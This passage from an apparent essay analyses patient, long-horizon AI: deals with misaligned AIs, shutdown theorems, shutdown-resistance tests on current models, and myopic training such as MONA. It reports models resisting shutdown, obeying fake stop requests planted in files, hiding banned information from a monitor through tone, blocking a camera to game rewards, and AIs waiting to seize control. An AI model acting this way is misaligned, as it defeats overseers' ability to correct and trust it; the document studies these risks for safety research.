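Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this reasoning to AIs about as powerful as humanity. He expects their power to grow as developers use more data and computing, and as AIs help improve other AIs. He is especially worried about abilities that appear suddenly in larger models. Other researchers have argued that some of these jumps come from tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. By Powell's calculation, a jump also has to be large compared with the losses from war to cause a war.

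Some bargains would change the balance of power. In Goldstein's example, an AI that agreed to have an off-switch would become weaker, and people could use their advantage to demand more. If people instead allowed the AI to improve itself, it would become stronger and could demand more from them. Among other remedies, Goldstein proposes limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and better ways to measure them.

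In Powell's model, a rising side has a reason to keep the peace until it is stronger, much as Yampolskiy expects. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War, which fought while they were still weak and rising. Goldstein adds that a rising side may strike first if it expects the other to attack.

### What people could offer an AI

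An AI that can't win now and would be worse off waiting may prefer a deal. Redwood Research focuses on early AIs that have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining lasting control and that expect more capable models to replace them. In return for payment, such an AI could reveal that its aims differ from its developers', report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research.

Redwood Research suggests that, if the AI has long-term goals, developers give money to a foundation that serves those goals. The foundation would invest most of it until society was stable and investigators could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Later investigators should have better tools for this, if the developers save the model and records of what it did.

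Deferred rewards would mean little to an AI with short-term goals. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* therefore proposes immediate rewards for an AI that admits to being misaligned. Developers could give it computing time in a secure environment, donate to a cause it favours, or let it keep running slowly in retirement. They would have to withhold anything it could use to seize power.

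Suppose a foundation promises to invest £1 million for an AI and pay out the fund after fifty years. The fund grows at 5% a year after inflation, with a 2% chance each year that it fails or its managers break the promise. The AI would have a 37% chance of receiving about £11.5 million. To an AI that discounts at 0.1% a year, this offer is worth about £4 million today. At a discount rate of 3% it is worth about £940,000, slightly less than getting the £1 million now, and at 50% it is worth less than a penny.

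*Let's compensate misaligned AIs* also gives a condition for when an AI would accept. Let C be the value of the payment to the AI and W the value of a takeover by AIs. Let p be the chance that people stay in control even if this AI works against them, and q the amount by which its cooperation would raise that chance. The AI cooperates if

Cp > (W − C)q.

With C at 10, W at 100 and p at 80%, an AI that could change the odds by one percentage point would cooperate, because 8 is more than 0.9. If it could change them by ten points, it would betray people, because 9 is more than 8. Trust matters as much as the size of the offer. If the AI thought it had only a 10% chance of receiving what it was offered, C would fall to 1, and it would betray people even if it could change the odds by only one point.

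A deal requires the least from people when a limited reward can satisfy the AI. If an AI wants as many copies of something as possible, even a huge reward may be tiny compared with what it would gain from a takeover. One option in the proposal is to give an AI 1% of the future's resources for every percentage point by which it reduces the risk of catastrophe, with the caveat that people would struggle to make such a large promise credible.

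### What would make the promises credible

Once an AI has admitted that it is misaligned, its developers have the information they wanted and could retrain it without giving the promised reward. People are then like Powell's rising side, because they can promise a reward today but will have less reason to deliver it later. AIs also have reason to be suspicious, since researchers often deceive them in tests.

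Redwood Research's foundation is partly an answer to this problem. An AI can't sign a legally binding contract, but trustees could represent it and hold the money from the start. Developers could also build a track record by paying promptly for help they can check at once. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal for developers to mark genuine offers with a tag that they never use when deceiving a model.

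The law professor Peter Salib goes further and argues that AIs should be able to own property and make contracts. That would make deals easier to enforce, but a patient AI could also reinvest its payments for centuries. A promise that people can't easily break may therefore give the AI more power in later bargains.

The AI's own promise is just as hard to rely on. Developers can confirm a security flaw within hours, but they may be unable to tell whether an AI has stopped sabotaging their work. Deferred payment helps because the AI gets nothing if people lose control or later discover that it cheated. But an agreement made in one conversation may not affect what the same model does in another. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal so that the terms are available to it in every conversation.

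Payment could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. Transformer warns that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might scheme in order to sell the evidence. Ordinary training rewards have a related problem, because a model rewarded for saying it was misaligned would learn to say so whether or not it was true.

In one of the few experiments on deals, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the money. But offering a donation changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment also didn't test whether a model would give up something now for a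 reward decades away.

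## Why patient agents are harder to oversee and shut down

If people can't reach a reliable deal with an AI, they may want to switch it off. That is easy with a program like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, because it has no information about being switched off and no way to prevent it. A more capable AI might disable its off-switch, copy itself to another server or talk people out of using the switch. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) argues that the more patient such an AI is, the more it will give up to influence whether people turn it off.

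Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015. In Thornley's version, the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Competence matters because if developers could make agents safe only by making them useless, they might build unsafe ones instead.

An AI that always did what people wanted would also shut down when they wanted it to, but nobody knows how to build one reliably. Thornley notes that developers might manage only to give an AI the wishes people have now. If those wishes changed, as the coastal city's might by 2126, people would need some way to turn the AI off.

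### Three theorems about the off-switch

Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to make them press it. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and try to cause it if it prefers the outcome of being shut down. The proof requires six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no preference about tampering with the button in itself.

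This result would not apply to an agent that didn't care whether it stayed on, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent can seldom be neutral about that. Suppose an AI's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five of them in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it has no preference between a short life with three facts and a long life with three, it must prefer a long life with four facts to a short life with three. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, it can be neutral about at most six.

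Interfering with a button takes time and energy, so an agent might still decide that it wasn't worth the trouble. The third theorem concerns how much trouble an agent will accept. It applies to any agent that meets four conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Its preferences are consistent, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
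- It judges a history only by how far it achieves its goals at each step and by when a shutdown occurs.

Let N be the history in which the agent carries on as normal, and S the history that matches N until people switch the agent off at some later date. N⁺ is a variation on N in which the agent achieves e units less early on and k × e units more after that date. N⁻ is another variation, in which it achieves e units more early on and loses a larger amount later. A patient agent prefers N⁺ to N, and N to N⁻.

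If the agent considers N at least as good as S, it prefers N⁺ to S, so it would accept e fewer units early on to avoid the shutdown. If it prefers S to N, it also prefers S to N⁻, so it would accept the same early loss to bring the shutdown about. A more patient agent needs a smaller k, so it will give up more early on for the same later gain. For a benefit fifty years away, an agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 needs k to be at least 194, while one with a discount factor of 0.999 needs only 1.05.

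In Thornley's example, the fact-finding AI would rather find 101 facts next year than 50 this year if it is even modestly patient. If people were going to switch it off before next year's work began, and it could prevent this only by spending all of this year interfering, it would give up the 50 facts to get the 101.

A simplified example shows how much patience matters. Suppose people will switch an AI off in fifty years, and it would lose 100 units of value in that year. If acting today would cut the chance of shutdown from 100% to 50%, the most it would give up today to do so is 0.5 × 100 × δ⁵⁰ units, where δ is its yearly discount factor, which is closer to 1 for a more patient AI.

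| Yearly discount factor | Weight on year 50 | Most the AI would pay today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.26 units |
| 0.97 | 0.22 | 11 units |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 30 units |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 48 units |

The impatient AI in the top row would give up very little to influence the decision, while the one in the bottom row would give up as many as 48 units, more than 180 times as much. If the second AI also faced a 2% chance each year of ceasing to exist for some other reason, its limit would fall to about 17 units.

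Thornley's proof doesn't settle whether an agent would ever get the chance to make such a trade, or whether people could make the losses from interference outweigh the gains. But he argues that people can't simply make agents impatient for the sake of safety, because agents that won't sacrifice anything now for a later benefit are of little use.

Developers could also try to train an AI to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would be enough. The AI might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, such as blocking someone's way to the button, and not others, such as making threats or building a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the AI when it has an unusually good opportunity to tamper. A patient AI has more reason than an impatient one to search for new methods and to overcome its reluctance to use them.

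### Whether an AI would ignore an order to stop

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks what such theorems imply for the most feared case, in which an AI is about to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster and people tell it to stop. He challenges only one of the first theorem's six conditions, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button.

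Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem describes only unconditional preferences, because nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog unconditionally prefers to eat the thing, but conditional on hearing the order, it prefers to drop it.

A shutdown request could change an AI's choice in two ways. First, the request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so an AI that wanted to avoid disaster might prefer to be off. Second, an AI that cared about people's wishes would care whether it obeyed or resisted. Neither response requires perfect alignment. Thorstad's dog often disobeys him, "but he will not eat me." The theorems therefore don't show by themselves that shutdown would fail in a catastrophe. That conclusion also requires showing that the AI would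 care very little about human wishes or would badly misunderstand why people were asking.

Thorstad makes a similar point about the informal argument that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. An AI may have many goals, and a catastrophe would defeat a good number of them.

He doesn't discuss Thornley's third theorem, but part of his objection applies to it too. That theorem assumes that an agent judges a history only by its achievements and the date of any shutdown, so it doesn't cover an agent that also dislikes disobeying people in itself.

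The objection is weaker against a patient AI that acts before anybody has asked it to stop. Suppose the AI foresees in 2026 that the city council will want to switch it off in 2076, and spends the next fifty years making itself indispensable. It disobeys no order, because nobody has given one yet. An AI with enough respect for people's wishes wouldn't do this, but that respect would have to guide everything it did, not only its response to a direct request.

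Patience also matters in a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that Thorstad reviews. The agent faces a situation unlike any in its training. It can shut down or move on to other states, including one it can keep returning to. Suppose it has learned aims that make shutdown the best choice. If we swap the rewards for being off and for being in the state it can revisit, a sufficiently patient agent will prefer to stay on. If the agent was equally likely to learn either set of aims, its chance of choosing shutdown is at most one half, and each additional state it can revisit lowers that limit.

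Thorstad rejects the assumption that both sets of aims are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it never saw one in training. A model might similarly extend a habit of obeying shutdown requests to new situations. Researchers can test how far current models do this.

### Shutdown tests on current models

In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of 13 models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials to finish a set of maths problems. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models, not including Grok 4, with even clearer instructions. The tasks were short, so these tests show how models weigh conflicting instructions, but not whether a model would give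 something up today to keep running for decades.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley also worked on, tested seven newer models. The researchers inserted requests to stop at various points in recordings of software work, and let the models check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on one set and 11.7% on another, so compliance doesn't always carry over even from one kind of programming to another.

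Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still carried on, sometimes explaining that they had work to finish. When the researchers removed the signatures, Qwen's rate on its worse set of tasks rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Without signatures, some models were also easy to fool. The researchers hid fake requests in files the models read while working, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one.

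A mind that ran for a century would face this problem repeatedly. The company that held the key in 2026 might be bankrupt by 2050, and two successors might both claim the key. If the mind couldn't reliably tell which successor was entitled to stop it, it would risk ignoring a valid order or obeying an invalid one.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their tests begin when the request arrives, so an AI that had persuaded its operator never to send one, the kind of interference the third theorem is about, would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing goals the researchers had given them, not their own. A model might also suspect that it is being tested. Two other AI models judged how much the transcripts looked like tests, on a scale where 1 means certainly a test. They scored transcripts from the standard programming tasks at about 0.95 or higher, and transcripts built from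 real developers' conversations at 0.79, about the same as records of ordinary use.

### What a clean record can show

People might instead judge a long-lived mind by its record. Suppose the coastal city's mind has run for ten years without a serious failure. If it has the same chance p of failing every year, and the years are independent, the chance of ten clean years is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, we ask which p would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

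(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 26%.

Ten good years are therefore compatible with a one in four chance of failure each year.

| Years without a failure | Highest plausible yearly failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a century without an incident is consistent with an incident rate so high that the next century would have only a 5% chance of passing without one. After ten years without an incident, requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% raises the upper bound on the annual probability of an incident to 37%.

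Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects that nobody has seen yet. They use the rule of three, which says that if none of n patients suffered a particular harm, the highest plausible risk is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require this calculation because the absence of a side effect in a trial doesn't prove that the drug can't cause it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

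A medical trial that follows patients for six weeks can't reveal a harm that takes ten years to develop, even if it enrolls 3,000 people. Similarly, if a developer ran a thousand copies of a mind for a year without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate would be about 0.3% a year, but the test wouldn't show how the copies behave in their second year. The copies would also share the same flaws, so a thousand successes might be little better evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests (2022)* shows that when tests may be related in this way, a run of successes can lower an assessor's confidence. The assessor then needs other evidence to rule out the worrying explanations for the successes.

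Confidence also falls as people look further ahead. Suppose the council thinks it equally likely that the mind has no dangerous fault or that it has one which causes a failure in 5% of years. After ten years without a failure, the chance that it has no fault rises to 63%. The council can then be 85% confident of another ten years without a failure, but only 63% confident of a century without one, because a faulty mind would almost certainly fail in that time. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems (2025)* shows more generally that, as the period ahead grows longer, a cautious assessor's confidence falls towards the lowest probability, given the record, that the software has no fault at all.

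All these calculations assume that a faulty mind fails at random. But a fault might show only in circumstances the mind hasn't met, such as a war or an unguarded chance to take control. Until those circumstances arose, a mind with the fault would have the same perfect record as a mind without it, so the council's odds would stay at 50% after ten clean years, or even a hundred. A mind deliberately waiting to grow stronger would be one example.

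### When overseers leave before the results arrive

Some mistakes take decades to show. Suppose a mind advises a city council each year on where to allow building, and it takes thirty years to learn whether the advice was good. If the mind always underestimates erosion, the council will act on thirty pieces of bad advice before it sees the result of the first. If the mind gives advice daily, the council will act on nearly 11,000.

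By the time a plan lasting decades produces results, other people will be in charge of overseeing it. An overseer who serves for ten years and approves decisions at a steady rate will see the results of 80% of them while in office if results take two years, 20% if they take eight, and none if they take ten or more. She can't learn from results she never sees, and voters can't easily hold her responsible for them. She also has a reason to let doubtful plans continue, because stopping one would bring complaints during her term, while the damage from letting it run would come during someone else's.

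An overseer's successors may not know why she approved a plan. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons had forgotten how to make a material it needed to refurbish old warheads. It had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood it had left. When scientists recreated the material, they found it depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The first makers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even careful records might not have mentioned it.

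A long-lived mind would itself be the one who still remembered the reasons for every decision. A new overseer who wanted to know why a city had banned building on a hill in 2031 would find it easiest to ask the mind. Over several generations, overseers could come to depend on the mind to understand what they were supposed to check.

### Checks that fit a long plan

The council can ask for results it can check early. It could ask the mind to predict how far a sea wall's foundations will settle by 2028 and what repairs will cost each winter, rather than wait until 2076 to find out whether the wall works. If the mind made twenty such predictions a year and none of the first 200 was badly wrong, the rule of three would put its rate of bad errors below 1.5%. The council would learn far more this way than from ten years of waiting, but only about short-range predictions. Human forecasters, at least,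 become less accurate with every extra year they try to predict ahead.

Milestones can also distort a plan. If the council judges the mind every two years, a wall that looks impressive in two years will be rated above a salt marsh that takes thirty years to grow, even if the marsh would protect the city for longer. A mind that was behaving well only until it had a chance to act against the council would also take care to meet every milestone.

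Written reasons and predictions help later overseers separate bad luck from bad judgment. Before the council approves a plan, the mind can record why it recommends the plan, how likely it thinks each important outcome is, and what evidence should lead people to abandon the plan. A single flood that the mind had called a 10% risk would be little proof of bad judgment, but if half of all the events it had called 10% risks happened, the council would know that the mind underestimated danger. Keeping these records in an archive outside the mind's control would also let new overseers learn the history of a decision without relying on the mind's account.

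But the reasons a mind writes down may not be the ones it acted on. Biyani and colleagues caution that the explanations models gave for carrying on don't establish their motives, and on one set of tasks about half of the non-compliant responses gave no justification. Records also take time to review, and a fast mind could write more in an afternoon than a council could read in a year.

A stronger measure is to let the mind's authority expire unless people renew it. A plan then stops if overseers do nothing, so they don't have to find the evidence and the courage to stop it. The British Parliament has long used this method to control the army. From 1689 it authorised military discipline for about a year at a time, and today it has to pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years. The method's main weakness is that renewal can become routine, as it did long ago in Britain. But such powers do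 sometimes lapse. In March 2020 the US Congress let a surveillance power from the Patriot Act of 2001 expire, after extending it several times.

Suppose the mind needs its licence renewed every five years and has a 90% chance of renewal each time. This is like a hazard rate of about 2% a year, so the mind has less reason to invest in preventing a shutdown fifty years away. But by Thornley's first theorem, it has a reason to influence the next renewal, which is only a few years away. An expired licence would have no effect on a mind that owned its computers and power supply, so expiry would have to cut off something the mind needed and couldn't replace.

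This protection would also stop some good plans, since at those odds only 35% of fifty-year plans would reach their end. The council could reduce the loss by dividing plans into stages that each leave the city safe if nothing follows. Buying the land behind the beach would be such a stage, but building half a sea wall would not. Some worthwhile projects can't be divided, and the council would have less chance to correct a mistake in those.

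Overseers also have to hand over their work to successors. Staggered terms, which help a council keep its promises, also let experienced overseers train new ones, so newcomers don't have to learn the job from the mind they supervise. Overseers could pass on the signing keys in the same way, and practise a shutdown every year to check that the keys still work.

An overseer who has worked with the mind for twenty years may have come to trust it too much. For a similar reason, American law makes the lead partner on a public company's audit step aside after five years. The replacement is more independent but knows less about the company. Supervision also costs money for as long as the mind exists. A supervisory body that spent £1 million a year would need an endowment of about £50 million if its investments earned 2% after inflation, and a city that couldn't afford this might be tempted to let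 the mind pay for its own supervision.

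## Limiting how far ahead an AI cares

Supervising a patient mind for a century takes a lot of resources, so some researchers would rather build myopic AI, which cares only about outcomes within a short, fixed period. Thornley's theorems link an agent's patience to what it would give up to influence its off-switch, and an agent that gave no weight to what happens in 2076 would have no reason to prepare for a shutdown that year. Researchers have suggested several ways to make an AI myopic, and each prevents different behaviour.

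### Discounting, deadlines and short plans

The simplest method is to give an ordinary agent a high discount rate. The agent still adds up all its future rewards, but at 50% a year a reward ten years away counts for less than 1% as much as the same reward today.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) studies an agent that people might shut down and that could fight them for control. Suppose such an agent earns 1 unit a year, people have a 5% chance of shutting it down each year, and a fight would certainly end that risk. If the agent's yearly discount factor is δ, its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.95δ) if it leaves people in control and 1/(1 − δ) if it takes over. The most it would give up to fight is the difference between the two, which is about 21 units when δ is 0.97, 3 units when δ is 0.9, and 0.1 units when δ is 0.5.

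Steep discounting rules out fights that would require large sacrifices from an AI, but it allows fights that require only small ones. The AI also gives even the distant future some weight, so a large enough prize can still justify a long plan.

One way to limit how far ahead an AI cares is to give its rewards a deadline. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert, considers an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its rewards count normally until a set date and not at all afterward. If the date is 2030, a deception that would pay off in 2040 is worthless to the oracle, and it might even reveal the plan if a good answer earned it a reward now. But a deception that paid off in 2029 would still be attractive, and the oracle wouldn't care what condition it left the world in after 2030. It would also need a reliable clock, and the post suggests using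 radioactive decay. An oracle that could slow the clock might gain extra time.

The deadline can also be an event. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, the computer scientist Michael Cohen described an AI that works with one person in a sealed room. The AI cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens, so it gains nothing from its effects on the outside world. Cohen accepts that such an AI would be inconvenient for many businesses because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy.

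*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that runs indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. At each step it works out which actions would bring the most reward over the next N steps, takes the first one and plans again. It never develops abilities that would bring reward only after N steps, which makes its behaviour easier for overseers to interpret. If its designers gave it the wrong aims for the distant future, the mistake would have no immediate effect on safety. Holtman adds that people could exploit the agent's short planning horizon if they had to fight it. The agent could still do harm that brings it reward within N steps.

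The table compares the weight each agent gives to an outcome.

| Agent | In 2026, an outcome in 2029 | In 2026, an outcome in 2036 | In 2035, an outcome in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts at 50% a year | 0.22 | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| Counts nothing after 2030 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans five years ahead | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always plans five years ahead ignores 2036 until 2031, then gives it full weight. By Strotz's reasoning, this agent is time inconsistent, so if it foresaw the change, it might try to restrict what it could do later. Holtman's agent wouldn't do that, because its planning model leaves out its own later changes of plan.

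Holtman also designs an agent that cares about the distant future but stops automatically after a set number of steps, in case its overseers can no longer stop it. This agent plans as if the limit didn't exist, so it has no direct reason to remove the limit. It could still have an indirect reason to block its manual stop button. For example, threatening people into helping it would work better if they couldn't reach the button.

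### Letting people supply the foresight

An agent that looks only one step ahead would be bad at most jobs, because it would never do anything tedious for a later benefit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer should supply the missing foresight. Their method, from Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it trains an agent in state s to choose the action a that maximises

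r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this approval without seeing how the action turns out. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent instead maximises the immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later.

MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An AI hacks its reward when it scores well in a way its designers wouldn't want. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which is enough alone, such as disabling a sensor and later doing something the sensor would have caught. An agent trained with MONA gets no credit at the first step for a reward at the second, so its training gives it no incentive to set up the hack, even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

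An agent could still use hacks that take only one step, such as flattering a user or persuading the overseer that an action is better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that if other parts of a model's training give it a "character" with aims of its own, it might pursue long-term hacks that MONA never rewarded.

### Experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. They gave both methods the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

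In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Another AI judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which even a useless program could pass. Models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by independent tests. These results are averages over ten training runs for each method. The experiment was less like normal use because the researchers had told the model to behave like a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.

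The second task tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. Gemini had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. Over five runs, ordinary training produced models that scored higher than they could have without nationality, yet the monitor almost never caught them mentioning it. They had hidden it in the tone of the rewritten text. In one example, the model described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances.

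When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary models' performance fell sharply, while the MONA models' performance stayed about the same. The MONA models scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third task was a grid game in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box entering the hole. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead learned to do this, but agents trained with MONA didn't. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, an agent had to plan further ahead to do the task. Even with large errors, some planning lengths were long enough to do the task but too short to cheat.

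*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data DeepMind released for a neural-network version of this game. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath did not repeat the full training, so these figures aren't an independent replication.

Heath's own experiment replaced the perfect approval in that game with approval from a program that had learned from examples to recognise good and bad moves. The best agent never hacked, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. He acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result is clearer evidence of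 lost ability than of safety.

The source of the approval also matters. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a second, unchanging model finished the job. The agent learned to pass nationality to that model through the tone of its summary, and the hacking returned. The overseer therefore has to judge in advance whether a plan looks good. But that prevents the agent from learning good strategies that people don't understand, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, which Go experts first took for a mistake. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025.

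### A forest managed one year at a time

Suppose a village wants an AI to manage a bare hillside for a century. Planting oaks costs £20,000, and the timber will be worth £1 million in year 100. The village could instead sell the young trees for £100,000 in year 50.

A forest could be managed by a single agent that discounts at 0.1% a year, or by a chain of a hundred agents that each care about only one year. If the agents in the chain counted only their own year's income, the first would refuse to plant, because planting loses £20,000. Under a scheme like MONA, foresters would add an approval reward equal to the value they place on the future timber. The table shows the value each agent would place on the timber.

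| | At planting | In year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon agent (0.1%) | £905,000 | £951,000 |
| One-year agent without approval | £0 | £0 |
| Foresters who discount at 3% | £50,000 | £223,000 |
| Foresters who discount at 5% | £6,700 | £82,000 |

If the approving foresters discount at 3%, the first agent gains £30,000 by planting, and the agent in year 50 leaves the trees standing. If they discount at 5%, nobody plants. If the village replaced the 3% foresters with the 5% foresters in year 50, that year's agent would sell the trees. The foresters now do the long-term thinking, because each year they must judge how the agent's work will affect the rest of the century. They can study how earlier plantings grew before they judge a new plan. But if they kept only the AI designs whose forests had done well after thirty years, they would again be selecting for long-term results, including results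 an agent had faked.

The village loses a manager it can rely on to finish what it started, and may also lose better methods. Suppose the long-horizon agent worked out that letting birch cover the hillside for fifteen years before planting oaks would raise the timber's final value to £1.4 million. Foresters who saw only fifteen years of scrub might not approve this, and then no one-year agent would do it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting an agent explain its reasons before the overseer decides, though that also gives it a chance to mislead the overseer. The foresters could instead consult a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome, but traders might correctly predict that a plan will score well without mentioning that it does so by cheating.

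In return, the village avoids some kinds of deception. Suppose inspectors measure the trees on a few plots every ten years and reward the manager for healthy growth. In year 3, the long-horizon agent could suggest moving the plots somewhere easier to reach, then give them the best seedlings and most of the fertiliser. It could score well in year 10 while the rest of the wood declined. The one-year agent gains nothing from a score seven years away, so it has no reason to suggest the move unless the foresters would approve of it anyway.

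The village could also change its mind more easily. If it wanted to sell the young oaks in year 50, the long-horizon agent would have a reason to resist, because it would expect to lose £851,000 of value, whereas the agent for that year would follow the new approvals. This makes the chain safer for the people in charge, but it doesn't protect their predecessors.

A century is far beyond what anyone has tested. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes splitting a long-term aim into smaller tasks as plausible, but the studies it reviews include no benchmark that measures whether this preserves the aim, even over hours or days.

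### Whether people would settle for short-sighted AI

People have long-term aims and will probably want AI to pursue them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), with examples that include running companies, managing scientific experiments and pursuing political outcomes. Short-sighted systems could do parts of this work while people stayed in charge, but he expects demand for automating more and more of it. A forestry company that had to pay someone to review every year's plan might lose business to one that didn't.

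Developers already test for this kind of work. *YC-Bench* (2026) makes an AI run a simulated start-up for a year, over hundreds of turns. The AI can see only the last twenty turns, so if it doesn't write down which clients cheated it, it will make the same mistakes again. The benchmark rewards accepting losses now for later gains, which a myopic system can't do. As with METR's tasks, though, doing well doesn't show how far ahead a model cares.

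Barak and Edelman argue that people with short-term AI could compete with a long-term planner, which gives some reason to think the disadvantages of myopia might be tolerable. In his later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith also argues that short-horizon systems can do powerful long-range work if their supervisors can recognise good plans, even ones they couldn't have devised themselves. He thinks this looks quite a bit safer than giving an AI a long-term goal, but that people might well train AI with long-term goals anyway.

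Developers might also produce long-term aims without intending to. Carlsmith argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps is likely to do this by default. An AI rewarded only at the end of a month-long project has to learn to work toward results weeks away, and nothing in that training ensures that it stops caring about results when the project ends. He adds that myopia is a fairly broad property, so developers may find it easier to instil and check than a precise set of human values. Checking still isn't simple. If the foresters approve of planting oaks, an agent that cares only about their approval over the next year would plant them, and so would an agent that wants the forest to thrive for a century. The difference might appear only when the foresters changed their minds.

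### Later damage, haste and broken promises

A myopic agent will cause any amount of damage after its horizon unless someone penalises the damaging action in advance. An AI forester with a one-year horizon could save money by driving heavy machines over wet soil, even though the compacted ground might stunt the trees for decades. Human foresters could prevent this by disapproving of it, but only if they knew about the risk.

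Their approval also has to be far-sighted. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises the current practice of training chatbots on quick signs of satisfaction, such as users' ratings and their choices between two answers. People often prefer what pleases them now to what will benefit them later, so this training may favour immediate gratification over their long-term welfare. It makes a chatbot short-sighted because its judges are short-sighted, whereas MONA needs judges who consider the long term.

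Impatience can also make an AI hasty. In Thompson's model, an impatient ruler has more reason to seize everything at once, and a high discount rate brings a takeover attempt forward just as a high hazard rate does. An early attempt is more likely to fail, but it also gives people less time to prepare. But an AI with a strict one-year horizon would never attempt a takeover that took more than a year to pay off.

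A short horizon also removes the main reason to keep promises. An agent that doesn't care about the next round of a repeated game will cheat whenever it would gain from cheating in the current one.

Overseers could restore some cooperation by approving of actions that honour old agreements. If the village had promised a neighbour to leave a path through the wood, the foresters could penalise any agent that blocked it. The neighbour would then rely on the village and its foresters, who have a continuing relationship to protect, rather than on an agent that will have no interest in the path next year.

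### The proposal to restrict long-term planners

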